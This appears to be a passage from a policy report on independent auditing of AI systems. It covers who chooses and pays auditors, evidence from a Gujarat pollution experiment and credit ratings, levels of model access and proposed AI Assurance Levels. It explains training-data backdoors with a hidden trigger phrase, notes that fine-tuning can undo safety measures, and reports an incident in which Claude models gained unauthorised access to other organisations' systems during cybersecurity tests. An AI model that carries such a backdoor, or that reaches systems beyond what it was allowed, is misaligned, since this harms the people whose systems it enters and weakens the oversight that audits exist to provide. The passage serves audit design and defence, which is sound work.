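The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an auditor from a regulator who uses the audited company's own model to assess that system's account of itself gets 3, 0 and 0, so 0 overall. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an average would give too much credit, because someone seeking an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one safeguard. Two other rules make high grades harder to get. If either side does not disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must issue the final opinion.

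A little probability shows why the substrate matters. Let *p* be the chance that the audited system misses a fault, and suppose the AI auditor has the same chance. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss the fault is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1, this is 0.01 when the misses are unrelated and 0.1 when they always coincide. In the latter case the auditor catches nothing that the system missed. Adding auditors helps less than one might expect, because *n* auditors with correlation ρ are worth only

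*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text rather than auditing anything, so the figure may not carry over. It does suggest that buying models from different companies leaves much of the problem in place.

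The protocol's example is an AI agent that compares invoices with purchase orders and flags discrepancies. Suppose an internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the faults one agent misses have a cause that affects both. Of 100 faults the original agent missed, the auditing agent would therefore miss at least 90 and catch nearly all of the other ten. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so about six of the 100 would reach the report.

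That result applies only to faults that leave a trace in ordinary logs. If an operator rewrites the logs afterwards, the team finds nothing. The table compares several arrangements by their results for the type of fault they handle worst:

| Arrangement | Party, substrate, evidence | Overall grade | Missed faults that get reported, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
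| Outside firm, same model, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different substrate, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different substrate, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different substrate, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different substrate, protected records | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 85.9% |

As Ghanem and Al-Bander make clear, the percentages come from assumptions, not measurements of real audits. The most striking comparison is between the internal team with a different model and the outside firm with the same model, because it implies that technical variety can matter far more than using an outside auditor. But it depends on the guess that internal teams report 60% of what they find. If they reported only 10%, their result would drop from 51.6% to 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's.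 Anyone choosing between the two would need to know how often employees withhold findings, which cannot be learned from Ghanem and Al-Bander's model.

The scale for the controlling party is also too coarse. Ghanem and Al-Bander give notified bodies a 3, but by their own definition an organisation that the developer chooses and pays should get a 2. The AI Office's new arrangement fits neither grade, because the Commission appoints the body and the developer pays it. An internal audit team that reports to the board has no obvious place on the scale either. The scale also leaves out who can edit or publish the report, and these rights were the main differences between the HireVue and pymetrics audits.

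The protocol is more useful as a set of three questions than as a grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three numbers, since two arrangements with an overall grade of 1 can produce anything from 0% to 51.6%. They also warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit provides only "well-attested irrelevance". An authentic log of the first page of a CV doesn't show what is on the second, so they ask auditors to state whether each important record is complete and what it leaves out.

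### Can an assessor be too independent?

More independence is not always better, because an independent assessor may have too little access to find most of the faults. Suppose the hiring program has ten serious faults. The developer's audit team, with full access, finds eight, but managers let it publish only three. A journalist who can use only the public web form finds two and publishes both. The journalist is far more independent, but the public learns about fewer faults. A court-backed reviewer who could examine the program as closely as the audit team might find six and report them all.

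The numbers are invented, but independent assessors often do have less access to the system. Bogen notes that a system can pass outside tests for bias while relying on unacceptable stereotypes that only an examination of its internals would reveal. The journalist might correctly report that the program gives women and men similar scores, without being able to see that it does so by marking women down for career gaps and up for something else.

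An outside assessor who depends on the company's goodwill has to choose between asking awkward questions and keeping access. A legal right to the evidence removes much of that conflict, though the company can still dispute what the right covers. The settlement gave Meta's reviewer a right to information, and the Digital Services Act gives one to auditors of very large online platforms.

Expertise is harder to secure by law. A reviewer who has never seen the extraction code may spend weeks learning where it is likely to fail, which the engineers who wrote it could explain in an hour. People who already understand a company's technology have often worked for that company or a competitor. A rule excluding everyone with such a background would remove some conflicts of interest, but also many of the best candidates.

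Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies were more involved where the risks to outsiders were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies helped design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence under the supervision of public bodies.

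For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals. They would leave most audits of company governance and security to private firms under public supervision. Their comparison with industries such as aviation is a reasonable guide to where independence is worth the expense, but it describes who does the auditing without showing whether the audits work. Regulators may be heavily involved in aviation because their involvement makes flying safer, or because crashes create political pressure for it. The proposal would also be costly, since a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees.

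An organisation also needs somewhere to discuss its problems frankly. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US government agency that advises on technology policy, accepts that pressure to publish internal assessments may make them less rigorous. One commenter it cites for this is a software trade association, which has an obvious interest in keeping the assessments private. But the concern is plausible, because companies already tend to use self-assessment to limit their legal liability, as Selbst argued.

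This is a reason to keep some internal assessments private, but not a reason to rely on them. In 2024, NTIA concluded that self-assessment was more mature than independent evaluation and often the right starting point, but unlikely to be enough. In the example with ten faults, the developer's team could use its private findings to fix faults before launch, and the outside reviewer could then check whether it had. The reviewer should see the team's full list of eight faults, not just the three that managers approved for publication.

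Several of the measures Bogen suggests for increasing independence need not reduce access or expertise. A company can pay a fee that does not depend on the findings, give up the right to edit them, and accept an outside forum for disputes about access. Protecting whistleblowers would help people at the company or the auditor report improper tests. Auditors can also use methods that others can check instead of proprietary ones that only they understand.

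Another suggestion, a competitive market with many auditors, could make auditors either more or less independent. It would stop a developer from becoming dependent on one firm, and an auditor with plenty of other clients could more easily risk losing a difficult one. But it would also make it easier for developers to shop around for a favorable opinion. The effect therefore depends largely on who chooses the auditor.

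## Evidence on who chooses and pays the assessor

Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the audited organisation pays the auditor in most external audits of algorithms. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations assessing the most advanced models rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Such payments could soften the assessors' findings. How much they do so, and whether they matter more than who chooses the assessor, are empirical questions, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

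### The little that is known about AI

No published experiment appears to have varied who chooses or pays an AI assessor and then compared the reports. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still lists as a subject for future research when and why AI evaluators lose their impartiality.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market in which evaluators depend on developers for revenue. When the simulated actors followed simple rules, this dependence slightly increased market concentration, though the increase could easily have been due to chance. When language models played the actors, concentration fell, but the sample was only two. The result is not much use because its direction changes with the type of simulation, and market concentration does not show whether reports are accurate.

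*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of software that looks for broken bones in medical images. The software found 94% of fractures in four industry-funded studies, compared with 89% in 11 studies without such funding. But it correctly cleared 86% of images without fractures in the funded studies, compared with 90% in the others. If industry funding simply made the software look better, both figures should have been higher in the funded studies. The margins of error also overlap.

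There are often too few independent studies for a good comparison. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 38% of 131 studies of eye-imaging software were independent of the manufacturer. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable weights and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation.

Evidence from other fields gives more reason for concern. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research that found studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely as those without industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. However, companies may choose to fund studies of their better products, so it would take an experiment to show that the money changed the findings.

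### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The formal safeguards were strict, but there was little supervision. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

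In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
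| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None until a surprise round near the end | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each auditor's readings with those of the engineers, who typically visited about ten days later. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

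Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that shows compliance without being low enough to look suspicious. The engineers found only 19% of factories in that range.

Across all pollutants, the engineers found 55.7% of readings within the limits under the old system, and the auditors' reports put the share 28.8 percentage points higher. The new system narrowed that gap by 23.4 points:

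23.4 ÷ 28.8 = 0.81

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it audited a factory under the new system. Therefore, even if honest auditors were keener to join the new system, that does not explain the fall.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and a few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues reduced the influence of extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories,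 which were still over the limit afterwards. These factories risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported their pollution honestly. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when a factory was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

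### Separating payment from choice

The Gujarat experiment cannot show that changing who paid the auditors was enough to reduce false reports, although people who want to stop companies from paying their own auditors often cite it. The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them, how much they were paid and how much their work was checked. It also added the accuracy bonus before the researchers measured the fall in false reports. With only 473 factories, the researchers could not have tested each change separately with any precision.

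The changes may also depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories can still choose their auditors, the threat of re-checks has to outweigh the business that a reputation for leniency brings. An auditor assigned at random still cannot afford to take the measurements on a fee of 24,000 rupees.

Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that checking and rewards matter in their own right. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump under the old system. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked at a factory under the old system began to report more accurately at such factories, even though the factories still chose and paid them.

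A laboratory experiment separates payment from choice more cleanly. In Pensamiento and Valdés's *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, participants played firms and auditors. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm treated its workers and surroundings responsibly, then reported it as good or bad. The auditor's fee was always 60 tokens, but the hiring arrangement varied. Pensamiento and Valdés's online appendix gives the share of favourable reports:

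| | Firm chose and paid | Firm paid, random match | Firm did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Second study | 69% | 64% | 62% |

In every column, the evidence implied an average probability of 54% that the firm was good. The overall differences in the second study could have been due to chance. When the evidence pointed to a bad firm, the contrast was sharper, and auditors the firm had chosen still gave a favourable report 42% of the time, about twice as often as the others.

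Chosen auditors seem to have been returning a favour. They did not convince themselves that the firm was better than it was. Firms also looked for lenient auditors. The firm with first pick chose auditors in 65% of cases when they had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time, but chose stricter auditors in only 34% to 42% of cases.

If these results hold elsewhere, a developer could keep paying for audits as long as someone else chose the auditor. They may not, because the participants were mostly about 20 years old, the fee was fixed, and nobody could offer an auditor three years of further work. The experiment also did not test an arrangement in which the firm chose the auditor and someone else paid.

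Field data show a similar pattern, but they don't separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers to international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better factories, but the difference is what one would expect if auditors favour whoever hires them.

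### Credit ratings and financial audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. It can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and buy the most generous, a practice known as rating shopping. The same thing could happen with the hiring program even if every auditor were honest. Suppose that each auditor has a 20% chance of passing a faulty version by mistake, and that their mistakes are independent. If the developer privately consults five auditors and publishes only the best report, the chance that it obtains a pass is

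1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of credit ratings. One compared an agency paid by borrowers with an agency paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. The other studied ratings of complex bundles of debt within a single agency. A team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Because both teams had the same employer, the difference may come from how close each was to the sale.

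In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies under which borrowers had to pay up front. This weakens rating shopping, since an agency no longer loses its whole fee when the borrower dislikes its opinion, but the borrower can still take its next deal elsewhere.

The US Congress reformed financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services, and a strict audit could have endangered that income. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors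 regularly, but Congress did not require this, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

These reforms are weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat. The law made several changes across a whole market, so comparing audits before and after it cannot show which changes worked.

### Reputation and familiarity

Leniency can also lose an auditor business, because clients have no reason to buy reports that investors no longer believe. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They suggest that reputation restrains auditors better in markets with a few large firms, but add that it has not been enough in the United States without regulation.

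Whether reputation makes auditors stricter depends on who relies on their work. A bank that refuses to lend to companies with dubious accounts gives auditors a reason to be strict, but the retailer's purchasing department, which wants a certificate for the file, does not. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which private inspectors were more lax when they faced more competition or could sell the client other services. This is a reason not to rely on competition to keep AI auditors honest.

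Changing auditors regularly also has drawbacks. Short and colleagues found that audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had visited the supplier before, which favours rotation. But less experienced and less well-trained teams also reported fewer. Both findings can hold because an auditor can know a trade well without knowing the client. In AI, the two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate because much of the expertise concerns one developer's tools. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that rotation would reduce continuity at AI companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning a client's affairs is expensive.

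### Other ways to pay and choose

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company, including payment by insurers or customers, industry levies, and funds run by regulators. They consider insurers and regulators particularly promising but recommend no single model, because there is so little evidence about any of them. The table adds public grants and random assignment. Its last column is mostly inference from how each arrangement would work.

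| Arrangement | Failure it prevents | Failure it may bring |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on all developers, paid into a common pool | A developer cuts or withholds the fee after a bad report | The largest contributors gain control of the pool |
| Insurer pays | The auditor profits from understating a risk | The insurer ignores harms that its policy does not cover |
| Regulator appoints and pays | The developer picks or dismisses the auditor | Political pressure, or a budget too small for a proper audit |
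| Business customers pay | The auditor serves only the seller | Each customer waits for another to pay, and nobody speaks for job applicants |
| Public grant | Nobody investigates a harm that no client wants examined | Funding stops when the grant ends, and the researcher has no right to the evidence |
| Random assignment | A reputation for leniency wins business | The auditor lacks the right expertise |

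Most of these determine only who pays. A developer that contributes to a levy but still chooses its auditor keeps the power that had the largest effect in the laboratory. Random assignment removes that power but doesn't determine who funds the work. Gujarat combined random assignment with a pool of funds, and an AI scheme would probably need a similar combination.

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a direct interest in understanding it, but only if they have agreed to cover it. If the developer's insurer excludes discrimination claims, it has no financial reason to ask about career gaps. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude. Until then, it is hard to say how much auditing insurers would pay for.

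A small levy could be enough. If developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion paid 0.1% of it, the pool would receive $100 million a year. At $300,000 per employee, including computing costs, that would support about 330 people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people now work full-time on outside safety assessment of the most advanced AI.

Public funding removes assessors' commercial ties to the companies they assess but can create political ones. *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, whereas political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. Stein and colleagues recommend funding audits through a mix of public budgets and industry fees, and appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. Appointing by expertise instead of at random leaves room for favouritism, but it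 avoids assigning a biological weapons specialist to audit hiring software.

### Who audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for advanced AI, modelled on the PCAOB. This nonprofit would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

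Gujarat is a warning about how such a body could fail. The state could already take away a dishonest auditor's licence, but this did little good while nobody repeated the measurements. The size of the penalty and the frequency of checks have to be considered together. Say that an auditor can earn an extra $10,000 by passing a faulty hiring program, and that inspectors repeat one audit in five and always notice the fault. The auditor expects to lose money by cheating only if the penalty exceeds

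$10,000 ÷ 0.2 = $50,000

If the inspectors notice only half the faults, the penalty has to exceed $100,000. For a small audit firm, losing its accreditation would cost more than that. But a regulator might hesitate to disqualify one of the few firms able to do the work.

The people who check auditors' work also need oversight. Duflo and colleagues point out that the engineers who repeated the auditors' readings might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

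### How far the results carry over to AI

The conflict of interest exists in AI and is not only about money, since outside assessors also need developers' goodwill to keep their access. A central pool would not remove this pressure, because an assessor with a guaranteed fee could still fear being left out of the next round of testing unless someone other than the developer chose the participants.

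Underfunding is also a problem in AI assessment. Gujarat's auditors charged less than the measurements cost, whereas assessors of advanced AI often get only a few weeks or even days, and a small fraction of the developer's computing power. A fixed fee that covered the real cost, with a fixed minimum period for testing, might therefore improve assessments even if nobody is dishonest.

The comparison is weakest on the criteria auditors apply. An engineer in Gujarat could remeasure the same pollutant at the same chimney and compare it with a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. A second auditor could check the hiring program's impact ratio in much the same way if the developer had kept the records. No such limit exists for deciding whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous to release. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field in which auditors lacked shared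 standards and tools, and Brundage and colleagues report that assessors differ even on what counts as a dangerous capability. Honest assessors can therefore disagree, and a bonus for agreeing with the re-check could reward auditors for guessing what the re-checker would say and discourage those who had noticed something new.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all certified for the same work, and more volunteered than the new system could use. Assessors of advanced AI specialise, with Apollo Research, for example, concentrating on deception by models and SecureBio on biological risks. If only two or three assessors are candidates for a task, choosing among them at random does little to prevent favouritism, and each will probably have worked with the developer before.

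Finally, the reduction in factory pollution depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. More truthful AI audits might change little if nobody acts on them, as has mostly been the case under New York's hiring law. Customers or insurers could apply pressure instead, but only if they see the reports.

Hiring software would be the most sensible place to repeat the experiment, because the measurements are simple and at least 11 organisations already do the audits. A city could randomly assign auditors to half the employers, pay those auditors from a common fund and have a second team recalculate one ratio in five. The city would first have to find out which employers use the software.

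## Access to evidence and levels of assurance

An assessor's access to evidence limits how much of the intended scope it can cover, and the assessed organisation usually controls that access. Even if a city chose an auditor at random and paid the fee from a common fund, the auditor might have very little to examine. This makes it hard to combine a broad scope with a high degree of independence. A journalist without a contract can ask about anything but sees little evidence. A consultancy invited by the developer may see the code and training data, but the developer can decide which code it sees, for how long, and what it may publish.

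At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of the most advanced AI had only the access that ordinary users have. The few with more access worked under individual contracts, usually confidential, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes what auditors can do with each kind of access. To illustrate the differences, suppose a dishonest careers adviser slips a few hundred fake applications into the hiring program's training data. Each contains the same odd four-word phrase and is labeled as having led to a hire. The model learns to give any application with that phrase a score near 100, and the adviser sells the phrase to clients. Security researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor.

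### Black-box access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough to test, for example, whether changing the names on a thousand applications changes their scores. Cen and Alur consider it the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. It also works with any kind of model, and the auditor can choose new inputs instead of relying on past data.

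A black-box auditor would almost certainly miss the backdoor. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible four-word phrases. If the auditor tried a million of them at random, the chance of finding the right one would be

10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. Queries can prove that a failure exists, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of them can guarantee that none exists without further assumptions.

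Black-box auditors also cannot test components separately. If a filter blocks CVs that contain hidden text, the auditor sees the rejection but does not learn that the model behind the filter would have given those CVs top marks. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

### Grey-box and white-box access

With grey-box access, the auditor gets some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Suppose the hiring program uses a language model to summarise CVs, and it describes a man and a woman with the same experience as "reliable". A black-box auditor would see no difference, but a grey-box auditor might see that the model had a 45% chance of calling the man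 "ambitious" and a 15% chance of calling the woman "ambitious". The grey-box auditor would probably still miss the backdoor, since the probabilities may look normal for every CV without the phrase.

White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. The auditor can therefore start with any phrase and keep changing it in whichever direction raises the score, instead of guessing phrases. This works better with images than with text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Approximate methods exist for text, but they may fail to find the backdoor.

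Even some successful black-box attacks depend on white-box access to another model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of the time, came from researchers who developed them on an openly available model and then tried them on the closed ones.

White-box access also helps auditors look for evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare sample conversations, but white-box access also makes it possible to train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier can do this, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers to the user's politics. The strength of this evidence depends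 on the quality of the classifier, though, and they acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

An auditor who can fine-tune a model (train it further) can also search for abilities that the developer has tried to suppress. Studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures. A black-box auditor might see only refusals and not learn what someone who stole the model could do with it.

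An auditor with access to all of the hiring model's weights would still not know where the retailer sets its cut-off, or whether the developer's engineers found the backdoor last year and did nothing about it.

### Documents, staff and training records

Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to information about how a developer built, tested and released a system. Such access may be the easiest way to find the backdoor in the example. An auditor who searched the training data for repeated phrases could notice that several hundred successful applicants had used the same four odd words. Auditors of real datasets have found worse, including child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training data.

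Internal test results help auditors avoid repeating work and concentrate on what the developer did not test. Interviews can reveal that staff skip a check that company policy requires. But documents and interviews do not show how the current model behaves, and the developer may supply only the more flattering records.

A request for records can also lead a company to find something it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found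 a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. An assessor who received only a summary of the original search could not have known that transcripts were missing.

### Letting auditors in without losing the model

Developers can reasonably worry that an auditor will leak a model or a trade secret. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to reduce this risk.

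A developer can let auditors analyse the model remotely without letting them copy its weights. However, auditors may still be able to reconstruct weights from apparently harmless information. For example, if an activation is 2 and its product with a weight is 6, the weight must be 3. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes about particular requests. Another option is to give auditors a mock model and mock data, let them write their tests, and then run the tests on the real model.

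Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. The agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Confidentiality agreements and penalties add a legal deterrent against leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk of passing know-how to competitors than auditors do, since developers regularly recruit from each other.

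Brundage and colleagues add that a secure test environment should also protect the auditor, by preventing the company from watching the tests and preparing for them next time. OpenMined, which makes software for analysing data its users cannot see, has tried such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They used secure enclaves, hardware that keeps each side's information hidden from the other, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

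Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise the company could prevent a bad finding by withholding the evidence for it.

Cen and Alur's minimum is compatible with Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is insufficient, because an audit can be informative without being rigorous enough for a high-stakes decision. Cen and Alur do not say when auditors need more access. Brundage and colleagues argue that access should depend on the risk and on how much confidence people need in the result.

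### Researchers without permission

Uninvited researchers avoid the conditions a company sets for invited ones but take on other risks. An AI company's terms of use may ban attempts to get past its safeguards, which red teamers have to make. The company may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal, and could close the researcher's account mid-study. It could also sue for breach of contract or, in the United States, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law.

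In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not protect someone who shows that the hiring program penalises career gaps, because that is not obviously a security flaw.

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people who meet certain conditions. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Researchers need both protections because a lawsuit can ruin them and losing an account is enough to end a study.

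Brundage and colleagues also recommend that policymakers and developers offer safe harbours on condition that researchers and auditors follow established best practices. They want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for harm. Under such a rule, a researcher who came across applicants' personal details and reported the leak might be protected, while one who published the details would not. But the condition could exclude people the safe harbour ought to protect, such as a journalist whose undercover methods no professional body has approved.

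Existing permissions for outside researchers are mostly narrow. Companies run challenges and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, but the companies choose the targets, as Anthropic did in its 2025 challenge. In the EU, approved researchers have a right to request unpublished data from very large platforms. That right should now extend to ChatGPT, but it does not protect someone who attacks the chatbot to see whether it fails.

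### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues recommend examining an advanced AI developer as a whole, which requires much more access than testing its latest product. Auditors would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, including who makes safety decisions and what pressures they face.

Information about hardware matters because a company could train or use a dangerous model without announcing it. Suppose a company's chips provide 100 million hours of computing in a quarter, and its records of training and customer use account for 85 million. An auditor who compared the two figures would at least know to ask about the other 15 million hours, which might have been idle time or failed experiments, or might have gone into a model the auditor has never heard of.

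The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. Every incident outside the categories either did not involve advanced general-purpose AI or did not cause very significant harm. The framework deliberately leaves out gradual social changes, such as the loss of skills as people rely more on AI. It also leaves out companies that only use other companies' models, so the retailer would need a different kind of audit.

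### The four AI Assurance Levels

Because few audits could examine all this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident the auditor can be in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high AAL could show with great confidence that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 |
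|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

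At AAL-1, auditors examine one system. They can query several versions of it, read the reasoning text the model writes before answering, and turn some filters on and off. They also see a limited set of internal documents and can interview key staff. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, but it includes the model's output probabilities, which Casper and colleagues would class as grey-box. The auditors largely accept the company's statements without verifying them, and they could not detect intentional concealment. They might report, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

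Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI. They acknowledge that some other professions would not consider such a brief examination an audit. They regard METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first examples of AAL-1. METR reviewed a later Anthropic risk report in October 2026.

AAL-2 gives auditors grey-box access to the main systems, with every safeguard removed if necessary. They also see samples of training records, past incidents and unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that they are testing the model customers use. They rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still trust that their samples are representative and that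 nobody is actively deceiving them.

Auditors who examine only a sample of a company's systems can miss a dangerous one. If a company runs 20 systems, one of them dangerous, and the auditors choose five at random, the chance that they miss the dangerous one is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. If the company can keep that system off the list they choose from, the chance is 100%. AAL-2 can therefore reveal negligence, but it cannot rule out deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

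At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to all models, can interview anyone relevant and examine any decision, and continuously receive internal communications about safety and security. Automated monitoring alerts them to changes in the company's systems and its use of computing power. The engagement lasts for years, and someone other than the audited company must fund it. The auditors assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. They should catch most concealment, but not an elaborate scheme in which the company has compromised the equipment or several parties are colluding.

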